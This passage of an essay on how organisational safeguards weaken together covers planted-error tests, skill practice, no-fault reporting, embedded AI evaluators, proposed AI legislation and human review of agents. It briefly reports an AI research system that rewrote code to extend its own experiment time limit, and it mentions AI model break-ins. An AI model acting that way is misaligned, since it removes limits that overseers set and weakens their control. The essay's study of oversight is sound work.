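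People have used planted errors in real workplaces. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, and researchers who slipped mammograms into a hospital's normal work showed that such a test can run for months. These examples support planting errors to measure a safeguard, but there is less evidence that organizations then repair the safeguards they measure. The tests also take staff time and carry a risk, because someone has to remove every fake stop order before it reaches a payment.

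### Practice without the machine

Planted errors may show that caseworkers have lost skill, but they won't restore it unless the caseworkers also get feedback and practice. Gan and Gan describe two industries that require practice by law. In the United States, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role every quarter. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job, and every operator takes a yearly operating test. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly.

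The agency might set aside an afternoon a month for caseworkers to decide claims without the system. These could be old claims with known answers, so the session would also be a test. Gan and Gan note that in medical training, simulation with deliberate practice has taught some specific skills better than traditional methods, so the practice need not use live cases.

A promise to retrain people when the system fails would not be enough. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to take effect. To have one unit of skill left after the three rounds of loss before the training takes effect, they must start with 1/0.9³, or 1.372 units. In the meantime, the organization could tell reviewers to object more readily. In Gan and Gan's example, accepting false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5% raises the share of errors that the least practiced staff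 catch from 21.5% to 50.6%. At the agency, that would mean many more claims waiting for a second opinion.

Keeping people in practice costs money too. In the same model, an organization that wants to catch at least half of all errors during any breakdown pays nothing extra if its automated checker is mediocre, because it would keep its staff in practice anyway. With the best checker, meeting that goal adds about 15% to its costs.

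Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, a framework for teams that work with AI, argues that the better the AI gets, the harder it is to justify spending time on oversight. Bara cites a guide for software teams that recommends "manual days" to preserve skill, but *HAIF* itself has not been tested in the field. The evidence that practice rules keep skills from declining is also indirect. Recent practice predicts how well pilots fly by hand, while studies of deskilling in colonoscopy disagree about whether there is a lasting loss of skill.

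### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Somebody often knows about a weakness long before a test finds it. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to land near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in a similar way and barely avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crews.

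The government's response included the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

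At the benefits agency, a caseworker could use such a system to admit that she had stopped opening original documents because the queue was too long. Her manager would probably never hear this otherwise. If an analyst and an appeals clerk reported similar pressure in the same month, whoever read the reports could see that three safeguards were weakening for the same reason.

Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and traffic control have also improved, so it is hard to tell how much reporting has helped. A reporting system can't reveal what no one has noticed, such as Anthropic's January break-in. Such a system also seems to conflict with naming the people responsible for decisions. The conflict is smaller if the agency protects people who report honest mistakes but still holds the safety officer accountable for what she does with their reports.

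AI companies may soon be legally required to report incidents to Congress. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that such a requirement could win large majorities in both parties, perhaps enough to overcome a veto. It would cover companies that prefer not to report, but Congress would have to define an incident carefully enough to include break-ins like those by Google's model. Unless the law protects employees, it may also make them more cautious about what they write down.

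### Investigators and evaluators from outside

Reports need readers who have no reason to suppress them. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents. It does not regulate airlines, so it can criticize the regulator as freely as the pilots, but it can only recommend changes. The Chemical Safety Board does similar work for chemical accidents. Such investigators can trace a failure across several organizations, but they usually start after the harm has occurred, and they depend on governments that may stop funding them.

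An evaluator who works inside a company could notice the weakening earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's monitors and how its staff respond to warnings, which an outsider can't judge from the model alone. Apollo is preparing to offer this service, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the incident supports its argument.

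Anthropic began such an arrangement on October 15. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received office space, company computers and access much like that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They can publish without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators need expertise and should hold no equity in the company. One security specialist, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replied that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people might be enough to track the combined state of a few safeguards, if they limited themselves to that task.

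In November, Anthropic's chief executive called for making such access a legal requirement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation with five elements, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes in more detail:

- Companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
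- Outside evaluators would work inside companies with access like an employee's.
- A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

The power to block would give evaluators authority they now lack. The 60-day waiting period would address a different cause of compound failure by giving people time to repair safeguards before a stronger model strains them again. Whether 60 days is enough depends on how long checking takes, which Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish alongside how long building takes.

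David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that it would serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that businesses that build many small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, telling critics that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies (Fortune, 2026).

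Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more on small firms. How much this counts against the plan depends on who would have to comply. A law limited to the few companies that train the most powerful models would not cover most custom models. But safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and alter, and his objection would apply to a law that covered them.

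Other critics think the plan would do too little. Common Dreams quotes two researchers at the AI Futures Project who fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval," because nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI liked much of the essay but noted that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have restricted the government's power to block models. But The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic did delay the main training of its own next model by at least six weeks.

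### Whether a person should approve each action

Most companies already have a simpler safeguard, a "human in the loop" who must approve what an AI system does before it takes effect. Some people who run such systems no longer trust it. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues that approval fatigue sets in quickly. He compares the approver to a nurse who runs to every alarm on the first day but not after weeks of false ones.

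Brandwine prefers "accountability end to end." Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record on whose behalf it acted. If an agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible, even if nobody approved the action that caused it. Amazon also forbids certain destructive actions and limits what each agent may do. These limits do more to prevent harm than accountability does, because identifying who was responsible helps only afterward, unless the prospect of being held responsible makes people more careful when they set up an agent.

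Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, agree that putting a person in the workflow is not enough, but they draw a different lesson, which is that overseers need to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, control it and step in soon enough. A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. In one case they recount, an AI system for scientific research hit a time limit on its experiments and tried to extend it by rewriting the code. Someone who saw only the finished result might have approved it.

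They want the companies that build agents and those that deploy them to share the work of oversight. Builders would make an agent's steps easier to follow and add pauses at important points. Deployers would give overseers time, training and authority, and would secure the right to inspect records after a failure. They did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where people examine methods unusually closely, so oversight may be even harder in an ordinary office. They might object that Brandwine's plan would turn anyone who deploys an agent without these conditions into a moral crumple zone.

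Amazon's conduct suggests that human review can still be useful. The company lost orders after an AI agent drew bad advice from an outdated internal wiki. It then required more senior engineers to review changes made with AI, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. This shows that Amazon's managers believed such review would help, but not that it did. The requirement is compatible with Brandwine's complaint about people approving a stream of routine actions, because a senior engineer may examine only a few risky changes.

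The benefits agency could make the same distinction. A manager with ten hours a week to review 400 stop orders has 90 seconds for each. If she reviewed only the 40 most doubtful, she would have 15 minutes. Research on attention and rare errors supports using the shorter list, because a larger share of its orders would be wrong. But if the AI system chooses the 40, the list will leave out errors the system can't recognize. The manager could check for these by also reviewing a few randomly chosen orders. The agency should also decide what happens when the list grows faster than she can review it. Under Zabolotnii's rules, an action that misses its required review must wait or stop rather than go ahead by default.

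### Tested and untested remedies

Several of these remedies have long records elsewhere, but mostly as ways to improve one safeguard.

| Remedy | How far people have tried it |
|---|---|
| An owner of the joint state who can stop work | Proposed, though rocket launches and factories have long used the power to stop |
| Changes that state their assumptions | Chemical plants must review single changes, but the shared list is a proposal |
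| Gates that cannot offset one another | Tested on synthetic cases |
| Planted errors | Used in airport screening and medical research |
| Unaided practice | Required of pilots and reactor operators, with indirect evidence that it preserves skill |
| No-fault reporting | Used in American aviation since 1976, with an effect on accidents that is hard to isolate |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | Under way at Anthropic since October 2026, too recently to judge |

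An organization that adopted all of these remedies would have more meetings, more software and more ways for one part to interfere with another. It might also feel safer than it was. Sagan's warning about redundant guards applies to remedies too. Suppose the agency adds a sixth safeguard that catches half of the errors that reach it. If staff then relax so that each of the original five misses 12% of errors instead of 10%, the share of errors that get past every safeguard will rise by about 24%, even if all six fail independently.

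Planted errors can show that a remedy isn't working. The agency could measure as many miss rates as possible before appointing a safety officer or adding a form, then measure them again a year later. If the caseworkers caught no more errors than before, and the officer had never changed a decision, the agency could drop the form and spend the time reading files.
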